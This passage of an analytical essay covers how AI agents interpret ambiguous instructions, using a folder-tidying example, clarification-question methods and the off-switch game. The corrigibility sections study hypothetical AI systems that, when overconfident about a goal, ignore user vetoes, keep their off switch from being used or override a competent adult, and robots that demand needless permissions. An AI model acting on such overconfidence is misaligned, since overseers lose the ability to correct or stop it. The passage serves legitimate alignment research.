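Clarifying the instructions still helped the robot decide which parts of the scene mattered. When a language model marked the relevant measurements, such as the laptop's position, 53.1% of its marks were correct with ambiguous instructions and 70.5% with clarified ones. Hwang and colleagues trained the final reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so those models' results are probably somewhat optimistic.

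Like a remark, a demonstration helps only if the person giving it would have acted differently under another reading. If a laptop is next to someone, a path that curves around both doesn't show which one the speaker had in mind.

The surroundings can provide evidence too. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot tasks such as "locate the barrel with the hazardous content" in unfamiliar places. For the barrel task, the robot found two barrels under tarps, removed the tarps and read the signs underneath. A language model chose the robot's actions and kept a record of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still uncertain.

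The robot completed 13 of 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, and 14 when it had step-by-step instructions. A planner that trusted its first search of the map and couldn't revise its plan completed only three. With so few attempts, the difference between 13 and 14 means little, but the advantage over the fixed plan is large.

In one of the two failures, the robot misread a request for "something to carry my robot outside" and suggested a packing box instead of a cart. A robot can learn which objects are available by exploring, but exploring alone can't show it what this person would accept for carrying a robot. Exploring helps settle a reading mainly when the surroundings contain evidence of the person's intentions, such as an archive folder from last year.

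Agents also use more tokens when they have to search for context. In *AM-Bench*, they used about 107,000 tokens per run when descriptions were complete and about 174,000 when the context was ambiguous or missing, yet they succeeded much less often in the second case.

### A robot that combines words, actions and questions

In BALI, Ghose and colleagues' method for a cooking robot, a language model lists the dishes a person might be making, based on what they have said and done. The robot then considers possible sequences of future actions for itself and the person, scores them by their relevance to those dishes and to the person's stated preferences, and takes the first step of the highest-scoring sequence.

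Before acting, BALI decides whether to ask a question. The cost of interrupting is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks if

H(G) > cost · log₂ n

where H(G) is the entropy over the listed goals and n is the number of goals on the list. It chooses the question that should reduce this entropy the most, such as whether the person wants red or white sauce.

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated trials. The simulated person stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made a recipe that fitted both. The recipes took 22.7 steps on average, and every unnecessary step by the robot counted as a mistake:

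| Method | Mistakes per trial | Most probable goal correct | Correct goal in the top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.69% | 89.75% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.50% | 98.09% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.20% | 98.77% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.90% | 98.85% |

GOOD and BALI without questions identified the goal about equally often, but GOOD made almost three times as many mistakes. This is evidence that identifying a goal correctly isn't enough to act on it well. However, the version of GOOD in this test was at a disadvantage in planning, because it chose its next action based on the most probable goal without looking ahead or considering the person's previous actions. In another test, the robot had a complete list of recipes and many worked examples of each. BALI made 0.12 mistakes per trial without questions and none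 when it could ask them.

Asking about two questions per trial clearly helped. However, some of the reported figures are inconsistent. With questions, BALI's last wrong guess reportedly came 6% to 7% of the way through a trial, on average. If so, it was wrong at most about 7% of the time, but the accuracy figures imply 21% to 25%.

Because the rule uses H(G), it can't detect two readings of a single listed goal, so how the list divides the goals affects when the robot asks. Suppose the list has "tidied" at 0.95 and "copied to a laptop" at 0.05. H(G) is 0.29 bits and log₂ n is 1, so the robot asks only if the cost is below 0.29. If the list instead split "tidied" into deleting the files (0.57) and archiving them (0.38), H(G) would be 1.21 bits and log₂ n would be 1.58, so the robot would ask at any cost below 0.76. The user's intentions are equally uncertain in both cases, but the robot asks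 at much higher costs when the readings are listed as separate goals.

The real-world evidence comes from three trials with members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project. In the trial where the robot asked about the pan or the bowl, it learned that the participant was making a salad. The participant still marked one step, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The goal "salad" was correct but didn't specify whether to add oil.

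### When the answer is another sentence

One objection to narrowing readings by asking questions is that the answer is usually another sentence, which may also need interpreting. If the user says "archive them", the system still has to decide what counts as an archive. Any further explanation will have the same problem, and Recanati's argument implies that no explanation could state every assumption behind it.

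The regress would be endless if a system needed perfectly precise words. But it only needs to choose among the actions available to it. Narrowing can stop when the remaining readings no longer conflict. In the earlier notation, this means that for all remaining readings z and z′, and all available actions a and b,

V_z(a) ≥ V_z(b) exactly when V_z′(a) ≥ V_z′(b)

For example, "archive them" might mean keeping the files somewhere colleagues can open them, or keeping them anywhere outside the project folder. Suppose the only archive is on a shared drive, and the alternative is to delete the files. Moving them to the shared archive satisfies both readings and deleting them satisfies neither, so the system doesn't need to ask which reading was meant, even though "archive" is still ambiguous.

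This rule also limits how much further explanation can matter. There are only three ways to rank two actions: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Each reading an answer leaves open must give one of these rankings, however many readings there are. A longer list of actions has more possible rankings, but still finitely many.

Pu and colleagues' benign tasks are a rough empirical parallel. The text of these tasks lacks some information, but every run reaches the same successful result without it. Their agents also tended to ask less when less depended on the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks with a user who was waiting to help, and 0.22 on benign tasks with a user described as very busy.

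Hou and colleagues found that the measured ambiguity of a question dropped sharply after one round of clarification. But the same model, using the same prompt, wrote the clarifications for both rounds, so the measure would also drop if the question still had other readings that the model couldn't generate.

Another response to the regress is to ask for something other than a description. In some of the coding tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues, the question was an input to the program and the answer was the output it should produce. Someone who wants a search function could say what it should return when searching for 3 in the list [3, 5, 3]. Software can check any program against that answer without interpreting the answer. But the answer covers only one case, so it doesn't determine what the function should return when the item is missing.

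A system can likewise show the user where each file would end up under each plan and let the user choose. This avoids the word "archive", but the user may miss the six-year-old lease in a list of 400 files.

The stopping rule is only as reliable as its lists of readings and actions. A reading nobody has thought of may still conflict with the others, and a new action can create a new conflict. If an administrator later gives the agent access to the user's private archive, moving the files there would satisfy someone who just wants them kept but not someone who wants colleagues to be able to open them. The system would then have to compare the readings again, even though the user's answer hasn't changed.

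## Choosing an action while several readings remain

A system often has to act before it knows which reading the user meant. The user may be away, or the answer may not be worth interrupting her for. Suppose "the user wants the project folder tidied" could mean deleting the old files (D), with probability 0.6, or archiving them (A), with probability 0.4, and the user has said nothing else to help the system decide.

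When choosing an action, the system has to consider both the probabilities and how good or bad each result would be for the user. The 0-or-1 reward in the open-universe game leaves out how bad a result is. Deleting files that the user wanted to keep earns 0, the same as leaving the folder alone. A system that maximized this reward would expect 0.6 from deleting and 0.4 from archiving, so it would delete.

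Here are some invented payoffs that do include the harm. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0, and c is the cost to the user of answering a question:

| Action | If the user meant D (0.6) | If the user meant A (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | +4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Archive | +2 | +4 | 2.8 |
| Ask, then do what the user says | 4 − c | 4 − c | 4 − c |

The expected value of deleting is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−5), or 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.8, for archiving. Archiving is much better, even though the user more likely meant deletion. It still gives a user who wanted the files gone a tidier folder, whereas deletion would lose files that the user may have wanted to keep.

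This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Archiving remains the better choice until the probability of D exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82. Even if a wrong deletion were harmless, worth 0 instead of −5, deleting would be worth only 2.4. Archiving is the better choice in this example mainly because it is a tolerable result for someone who wanted deletion.

In GOOD, the planning model may factor in the harm of a wrong deletion, but Ma and colleagues don't require it to compare what each action would be worth under each reading.

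### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is worth 4 − c, where c is the value lost by asking the question, and archiving is worth 2.8, so asking is better only if c is less than 1.2. This threshold is the *value of information*, the amount by which the answer is expected to improve the result. Without an answer, the system archives. The answer has a 0.6 probability of changing that choice to deletion, which improves the result by 2, so the expected improvement is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

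Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this rule into language-model agents. Let b be the agent's probabilities for what the user might want, and V(b) the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. If b_y is what the probabilities become after answer y, the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent subtracts the cost of each question and asks the one with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

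A rule like this can disagree sharply with one based on uncertainty alone. In the folder example, the value of asking changes with the probability of D as follows:

| Probability of D | Entropy (bits) | Best action without asking | Value of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | Archive | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Archive | 1.00 |
| 0.82 | 0.68 | Archive or delete | 1.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | Delete | 0.90 |

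The system is equally sure of the user's meaning whether the probability that they want deletion is 0.10 or 0.90, but asking is worth four and a half times as much at 0.90, because the system would otherwise delete the files. A system that asked only when its confidence was below 85% would not ask in either case. Asking is most valuable at about 0.82, where the system switches from archiving to deleting, rather than at 0.50, where uncertainty is greatest.

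Dong and colleagues compared their rule with several others, including confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. One test mixed guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. Across all tasks and penalties for asking questions, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was fairly demanding because the rule itself needed no tuning. But the experimenters set the payoffs in these games, whereas a system tidying a real folder would have to estimate how much the user would mind losing her files.

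*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow a similar rule, asking for clarification when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could achieve with full information. This expected loss, or *expected regret*, is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2 in the folder example, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

A system can also learn what the user meant by acting and waiting for a complaint. Suppose it archives the files without asking. If the user meant A, she gets 4. If she meant D, she tells the system to delete them after all, at a cost k to herself, and gets 4 − k. The expected value is

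0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (4 − k) = 4 − 0.6k

If correcting the system takes the user as much effort as answering a question, archiving first is better than asking, because there is only a 60% chance that she will have to correct it. Deleting first doesn't have this advantage, because a correction can't bring the files back. This holds only if the user notices where her files went and the delay does no harm.

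*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in a method called REVOIR. A language model writes several possible intentions, scores how well each fits the conversation, and simulates how a user with each intention would answer a question or correct an action. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected value of acting.

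On household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than a system that always asked, so the number of questions wasn't what limited performance. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers. With corrections allowed, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, while every other method needed more.

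More reasoning did not have the same effect. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at reasoning settings above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask. They simulated all the users, and real users may be slower to notice mistakes or less willing to correct them.

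REVOIR represents possible intentions as sentences, and a language model rates how well each action satisfies them. If the only intention on the list is "tidied", and the model interprets this as deletion, the system will predict that the user would approve of deletion. It will then calculate no benefit from asking her or from choosing an action she could still correct.

### How certainty removes the reason to defer

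*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a more general version of this problem. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. Both want to maximize U, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who judges correctly allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore produces U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her decision, the robot has to rely on the average, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring to her is

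Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain can't be negative. max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If U could be either positive or negative, the gain is greater than 0.

For the proposal to delete the old files, U is 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4:

- E[max(U, 0)] = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4
- max(E[U], 0) = 0.4
- Δ = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0

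The gain is the loss of 5 that the user's veto would prevent, multiplied by the 0.4 probability that she would use it.

Now suppose the system has read "tidied" as "delete the old files" without considering archiving. It treats D as certain, so U is 4. Both terms in the formula are 4, and Δ is 0. The user is as likely as before to want her files kept, and a veto would still prevent the same loss, but the system's calculation gives it no reason to offer her one.

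Uncertainty between goal sentences makes up for only a little of this. Suppose "tidied" has a probability of 0.95 and "copied to a laptop" has 0.05, and that deletion is also worth −5 to a user who wanted the folder copied. A system that interprets "tidied" only as deletion calculates a 5% chance that the user would object and a gain of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Including the 40% chance that "tidied" means archiving raises the chance of an objection to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%, and the gain to 2.15. More evidence for "tidied" lowers the system's figure further, even though most of the chance of an objection comes from the archiving reading.

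When Δ is 0, even a small disadvantage to waiting makes the system act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of U should defer only if the person always judges correctly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

The user's objection may also fail to change the system's interpretation. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines an assistant that is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she is embarrassed to admit her plain tastes. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, a reading that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the user says. A missing reading is an error in the system's code, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*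 (2017) argues that a system should accept redirection despite such errors, because the first version of an advanced system may well have some.

There are two reasonable replies to this argument. First, current agents may not decide by calculating expected values at all. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, grants that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to such a rule. An agent trained to stop when told may do so however sure it is of the goal. Second, designers can require deference separately. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact their own terms in the system's objective, and combines them with the task reward in a strict order of priority. Obedience then depends less on the system's doubts about the goal, but the user still has to learn of the deletion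 in time to object.

### What a veto leaves out

The off-switch game compares a single action with doing nothing, but the folder example also includes archiving. Archiving the files without asking is worth 2.8, more than the 2.4 from proposing deletion and stopping if the user says no. The system can do better by using the proposal as a question, treating her refusal as evidence for A and then archiving the files, which brings the expected value to 4 before costs.

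For this to work, "no" has to mean "not that" instead of "stop everything". *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes a similar point with a game of 100 rounds. If a robot proposes a harmful action in the first round and is told to shut down, it may do better to stay on and propose something else. The post's remedy is a third response, "wait", which lets the person reject a proposal without ending the game. If she says "shut down" when she could have said "wait", the robot has no reason to stay on.

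Giving the user a veto also tells the system little when the proposal is better than nothing under every reading. If the system proposes archiving, a user who wanted deletion will approve, because archiving is worth 2 to her and doing nothing is worth 0. Δ is 0 here even if the system knows about both readings, but asking her which action she prefers would be worth 1.2.

### When the user makes mistakes or lacks information

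The derivation assumes that the user judges the proposal correctly and that her veto costs nothing. In practice she may misread the proposal, or, as Neth points out, the system may mishear her answer. Suppose that "yes" and "no" get swapped with probability e. Proposing deletion is then worth

(1 − e) × 0.6 × 4 + e × 0.4 × (−5) = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is better than deleting outright, which is worth 0.4, as long as e is below about 45%. The tolerable error rate falls quickly as the system becomes surer of D:

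| Probability of D | Gain from a perfect veto | Error rate that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

Sometimes a system should be this reluctant to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. The car has good reason to be confident about where to go. A system that has overlooked a reading is just as confident without good reason, and that confidence will lead it to override a competent adult.

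A system can also be too uncertain about its goal. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), such a robot has so strong an incentive to wait that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent the uncertainty accurately rather than add more to make the robot obedient.

If the burden on the user of considering a proposal exceeds 2.0, deleting the files outright is better than proposing to delete them, and archiving them is better still. Most actions have lower stakes than deletion, so even a small burden can outweigh the benefit of proposing them first. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. The robot would probably do nothing its owner objected to, but it would demand so much attention that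 it would be practically useless.

Even a free veto by a perfectly rational user can be a poor way to decide if she lacks information that the system has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. The code suits either an old or a new version of her operating system. She knows which version she has but can't see which kind of code it is, while the assistant can see the code but doesn't know her version. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

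| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A user with the old version expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a user with the new version expects 2 and agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The pair would do better if the assistant ran code for the old version without asking and asked permission only for the new code, which can crash an old system. That would raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

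But the assistant could tell the user which code it has. She would then allow only code that suits her system, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if an assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. Partial communication is less reliable. In some of their games, giving the assistant a slightly larger set of possible messages makes it defer less.

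In the folder example, the user knows what she meant by "tidied" and the system has a record of what is in the folder. If the system only asks "May I delete the old files?", she might agree, having forgotten that one of them is a lease the company must keep. Mentioning the lease in the proposal makes her much more likely to refuse for the right reason. However, Garber and colleagues assume a user who can absorb any message, and a real user may not read through 400 file names.

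### Comparing the policies

The payoffs make it possible to compare five ways of acting on an ambiguous sentence:

| Policy | What happens to the old files | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the likeliest reading | Deleted | 0.4 |
| Maximize expected value over the readings | Archived | 2.8 |
| Choose what every reading accepts | Archived | 2.8 |
| Ask | Whatever the user says | 4 − c |
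| Prefer reversible actions | Archived, then deleted if the user objects | 2.8 without a correction, 4 − 0.6k with one |

Acting on the most likely reading is quick and doesn't require the system to estimate payoffs. This works well when every mistake is about equally bad, as when the system has to guess whether to sort the recent files by name or by date, but badly when the action would do serious harm if a less likely reading were correct.

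Maximizing expected value takes that harm into account without being needlessly cautious. If the system has good evidence that D has a probability of 0.9, deleting is worth 3.1 and archiving only 2.2, so a policy that archives anyway yields 0.9 less value on average. But the calculation depends on reliable probabilities and on payoffs that are comparable across readings, and a language model may estimate both poorly.

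A far-fetched reading can then determine the decision. Suppose the model generates a reading in which a contract obliges the user to destroy the old files and keep no copies. It assigns this reading a probability of 1%, with payoffs of −500 for archiving and +4 for deleting, and scales down D and A to make room. The expected payoff of archiving falls to about −2.2, while that of deleting is about 0.4, so the system deletes the files to comply with a contract that probably doesn't exist. If the system can ask, a question is worth almost 3.6 on the same figures, and it should find out about the contract before acting.

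A system can avoid assigning probabilities to the readings by choosing an action that is acceptable under all of them. This resembles the test that declares a winner only if every permitted weighting of a rubric agrees. It works well for the user who wanted a light blanket, since a thin white one is light in both senses. No result fully satisfies both D and A, so for the folder "acceptable" has to mean "better than leaving the folder alone". Archiving passes this weaker test under D and A but fails once the imaginary contract is added, and deletion already fails under A. The more readings a system considers, the more likely it is to find an objection to every action and do nothing.

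Guarding against the worst case can also make a system ignore answers. If it always avoids the action with the worst possible result, and allows for even a tiny chance of having misheard, it will keep archiving after the user has said "delete them", because deleting could still have a payoff of −5. Neth describes a related problem, in which agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or use imprecise probabilities sometimes prefer to avoid free information.

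Asking is best when the stakes are high and the user is available and can answer easily. Asking also makes the system less dependent on its own estimate of which reading is more likely. But the user's attention is limited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on the same person, where every question about one task leaves her less able to help with the others. The system can look for the missing information itself, or continue with other work while it waits. For example, it could sort the recent files before it needs to know what to do with the old ones.

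Asking often also makes each question less informative. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), when an assistant asks only about doubtful proposals, each question warns the person that something may be wrong. If it asks about good proposals too, she can no longer tell the good from the doubtful, and she either approves them all or blocks some that would have helped her. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its judgment. In tests of *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to clarify instructions, systems that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they recognized when a question was needed.

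Of these policies, only the preference for reversible actions can help when the system hasn't noticed the reading that matters. If the system archives the old files instead of deleting them, the lease survives even if neither the user nor the system thought of it. The list of readings is usually incomplete, so this is a strong reason to prefer reversible actions. However, undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. A confidential file moved to a shared archive can quickly be moved back, but a colleague may already have read it. Some tasks, such as sending an email, have no reversible version, so a system that refused every irreversible step would never finish them.

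For the folder, the system can combine several of these policies by moving the files to a private archive and telling the user, "I've archived 400 old files, including a lease. Should I delete any of them?" The folder is tidy whether or not she replies. If she never reads the message, the files still take up some disk space, which is a problem only if she wanted to free that space.

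## Whether another representation would remove the problem

An assistant that archives the old files, reports what it did and waits for a correction is working around an unclear sentence. A designer might instead store the user's goal in a form other than a sentence. Whether that would help depends on which of two claims about goal sentences is true.

The modest claim is that goal sentences can often be read in several ways that differ in important respects, so a system has to keep track of the possible readings. The strong claim is that identifying a goal sentence makes no progress, because someone still has to interpret the sentence and then interpret whatever explains it.

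The folder example counts against the strong claim. There are 13 ways to rank the three actions (deleting the old files, archiving them and leaving the folder alone), counting ties. With the payoffs used earlier, archiving ranks above leaving the folder alone on both readings of "tidied", and this is true in only 5 of the 13 rankings. A system that knows only the sentence can therefore rule out the other eight, and it has a reason to archive the files instead of doing nothing.

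A defender of the strong claim can reply that this calculation is limited to two readings, and that nothing justifies the system in ruling out all others. Arguments by Jerry Fodor, W. V. O. Quine and Saul Kripke seem to support this reply. None of these arguments is about machines that infer goals, so applying them to goal sentences goes beyond what the philosophers claimed.

### Fodor on what sentences leave out

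Fodor argued in 2001 that sentences are less explicit than the thoughts they express. *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?* (Krempel, 2019) explains Fodor's example, in which a speaker who is asked the time in mid-afternoon answers "it is three o'clock". The speaker thinks that it is three in the afternoon, here and now, but no word in the sentence corresponds to "afternoon" or "here".

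A system of representation is *compositional* if the content of a complex expression comes entirely from its parts and their arrangement. Fodor held that whatever has content in its own right must be compositional, because this explains how people can think endless new thoughts with a limited number of concepts. He also held that a sentence has the content of the thought it expresses. If language were compositional, every part of the thought would have a counterpart in the sentence. "It is three o'clock" lacks counterparts for some parts of the thought it expresses, so Fodor concluded that language isn't compositional and gets its content from thought.

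Applied to goals, this suggests that "the user wants the project folder tidied" is an incomplete copy of a complete goal in the user's mind, and that a system that stores the sentence stores the wrong thing.

Krempel thinks Fodor's main argument is circular. She also points out that it conflicts with his earlier case for a language of thought, which relied on natural language being compositional. But one can accept his observation about "three o'clock", which is what matters for goals, without accepting the theory.

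However, the observation doesn't establish the strong claim. "It is three o'clock" excludes 22 of the 24 hours in a day, and looking out of the window usually shows whether it means 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. Fodor also assumed that thoughts have definite content, so his argument supports looking for a better representation rather than giving up on all of them. Even a perfect copy of the user's thought might not help. The office manager wanted every file more than five years old deleted, but she had not thought about the six-year-old lease, so her thought didn't address it either.

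### Quine on translation

Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) applies to descriptions of every kind. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit". The linguist then says "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Most sentences don't report something in plain view, so the linguist has to guess at their vocabulary and grammar and see how well the guesses work.

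Quine assumed that the only evidence about meaning is what people say and do in observable circumstances. He concluded that two manuals for translating a foreign language into English could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are in no way equivalent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this implies that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Quine's later book *Pursuit of Truth* extends the thesis to one's own language, since translating English into the foreign language with one manual and back with the other would give a perverse translation of English into English.

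If the same holds for goals, two groundings of "tidied" could differ and still both fit everything the user would ever say or do, so no question could decide between them.

A user's reactions can distinguish a request for deletion from a request for archiving. A user who wanted the files archived would protest on learning that they were gone, while one who wanted them deleted would not. The system may not have evidence of this difference yet, but it can get some by asking. This residual ambiguity comes from a shortage of evidence, whereas Quine's indeterminacy would remain even with all the evidence. If two groundings would never differ in what the user accepts, even when she knows exactly what happened, she has no reason to care which one the system uses.

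Some of Quine's examples clearly make no practical difference. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he points out that one could take a cat's name to refer to the universe minus the cat, if one reinterprets everything else to match. Similarly, "file" could refer to the universe minus a file, and "is in the archive" could be true of that object exactly when the missing file is in the archive. Every sentence would be true in the same states as before, so S_g and the ranking of actions would not change.

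Quine also expected translations to diverge less when a sentence is tied more directly to what speakers can observe. This is a reason to ask the user about outcomes, such as whether the old files should still exist, rather than what "tidied" means. *Pursuit of Truth* describes the indeterminacy of translation as "unlikely to obtrude in practice", and *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that it is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high.

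Quine's explanation of why translators seldom notice the problem is more worrying for designers. The linguist assumes that the speakers think as he does until he finds evidence against it, so he is "bound to impose about as much as he discovers" (*Pursuit of Truth*). A language model that fills in the meaning of "tidied" from its training data does much the same. The book also describes a translator who converses happily until something surprises him, and then wonders how far back he went wrong. He can still revise his manual, but an assistant may already have deleted the files by the time a similar mistake becomes apparent.

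### Kripke on following a rule

Kripke drew his argument from his reading of Wittgenstein and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, presented it as the argument that had struck him. Verheggen summarizes the central example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, but if she meant *quus*, she should have answered 5 this time.

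She might cite a rule she learned for adding, but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. She might instead say that she was always disposed to answer 125, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three difficulties for this reply. Her dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many numbers. She is also disposed to make some mistakes, which are not part of what she means. Finally, a disposition concerns what she *would* answer, while meaning concerns what she *should* answer.

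One can construct a similar case for goals by defining "tidied" to mean archiving the old files in folders with fewer than 1,000 files and erasing everything in larger ones. If the user has only ever had folders below that size, this bizarre reading fits every request, correction and example she has given.

Kripke's argument concerns "+", which is about as formal as a symbol can be, so it gives no reason to replace sentences with formulas. If the skeptic is right about "+", he is also right about a reward function that contains it. A computer running that function will return a definite number, but whether the number is correct depends on what the programmer meant. At most, the argument shows that identifying a reward function settles the goal no better than identifying a sentence does.

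A system also doesn't have to refute the skeptic before acting. With 400 files in the folder, the bizarre reading and ordinary archiving rank the available actions the same way, so the system can act without deciding between them. It would have to compare them again if the folder grew past 1,000 files.

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, responded by asking when other people are justified in saying that she means addition, instead of looking for a fact that makes it true. Roughly, they are justified if her answers agree with theirs. People who answer 125 will treat 5 as a mistake and correct it. The user and her colleagues would likewise correct an assistant that erased a large folder.

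This shared practice is weaker for "tidied" than for "+". Almost everyone agrees about 68 + 57, but sensible people disagree about whether tidying includes deletion. Practice rules out erasing everything, but it doesn't settle whether to delete or archive the old files. This supports the modest claim and provides little support for the strong one.

### What each representation leaves open

Even if no representation interprets itself, some may still leave less open than others, or make the gaps easier to find:

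| Representation | What it leaves open | Who can inspect it | What it can't easily express |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | Which reading the person meant | Anyone who knows the language | Tastes that are hard to put into words |
| Reward function over states | Whether its numbers match what the person wants | Anyone, for a few states at a time | How an outcome came about |
| Formal goal | What its basic symbols refer to | People who know the notation | Anything outside its vocabulary |
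| Learned vector | What it will lead to in new situations | Nobody directly, though testers can observe the behavior | An exception that someone states in words |
| Set of examples | Cases unlike the examples | Anyone, one example at a time | General rules, such as "never delete a lease" |

Ma and colleagues favor sentences over a neural network's internal representations because people can read both the goals and the uncertainty about them. This is an advantage, but reading a sentence doesn't show a user how the system interprets it. A user who sees "wants the folder tidied, 0.95" will probably agree, and won't learn that the system is about to delete her files.

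A reward function assigns a number to every state, so it leaves the system nothing to interpret. But if each of 400 files can be kept, archived or deleted, there are 3^400 possible results (more than 10^190), and nobody can check the numbers assigned to more than a tiny fraction of them. A reward that depends only on the final state also can't distinguish files deleted after a colleague approved from the same files deleted without asking, unless the designer includes that history in the state.

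A learned vector is a list of numbers that a neural network computes, for example from someone's past choices, and passes to a policy. It might capture a preference that the person can't describe, such as which photos she finds cheerful. But if every file she archived was both old and a spreadsheet, the vector may encode either feature. She can't tell which from the numbers, or cross out the wrong one as she could in a sentence.

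Specifying a goal with examples avoids some disputes about words, but any finite set of examples fits many different rules, as Kripke's skeptic argues. If ten yes-or-no features describe an outcome, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. When a user has judged only 20 of them, the system can extend those judgments to the other 1,004 only by assuming which similarities matter.

A sentence can supply that idea. Gur-Arieh and colleagues speculatively propose that, in content moderation, a model could compare each new case with examples of what is allowed and prohibited and explain which it resembles more, much as a common-law judge reasons from precedent. For the folder, last year's archive would be an example favoring archiving over deletion, while the word "tidied" would indicate that the files' location matters more than, say, their authors. Storing both the sentence and the example seems better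 than replacing one with the other.

### When the person hasn't decided

All these representations assume there is a goal to represent. Ma and colleagues draw on two lines of work that cast doubt on this. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. In his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the experimenters asked. The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions as partial plans that people fill in over time.

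The user may have decided that she wants a tidy folder by Friday without deciding what should happen to the old files. She isn't indifferent, since she will care what happens to them once she thinks about it, but no reading is correct yet. The 0.6 for deletion is then at best a forecast of what she will decide, not the probability that she already means deletion. Her decision may also depend on how the system asks.

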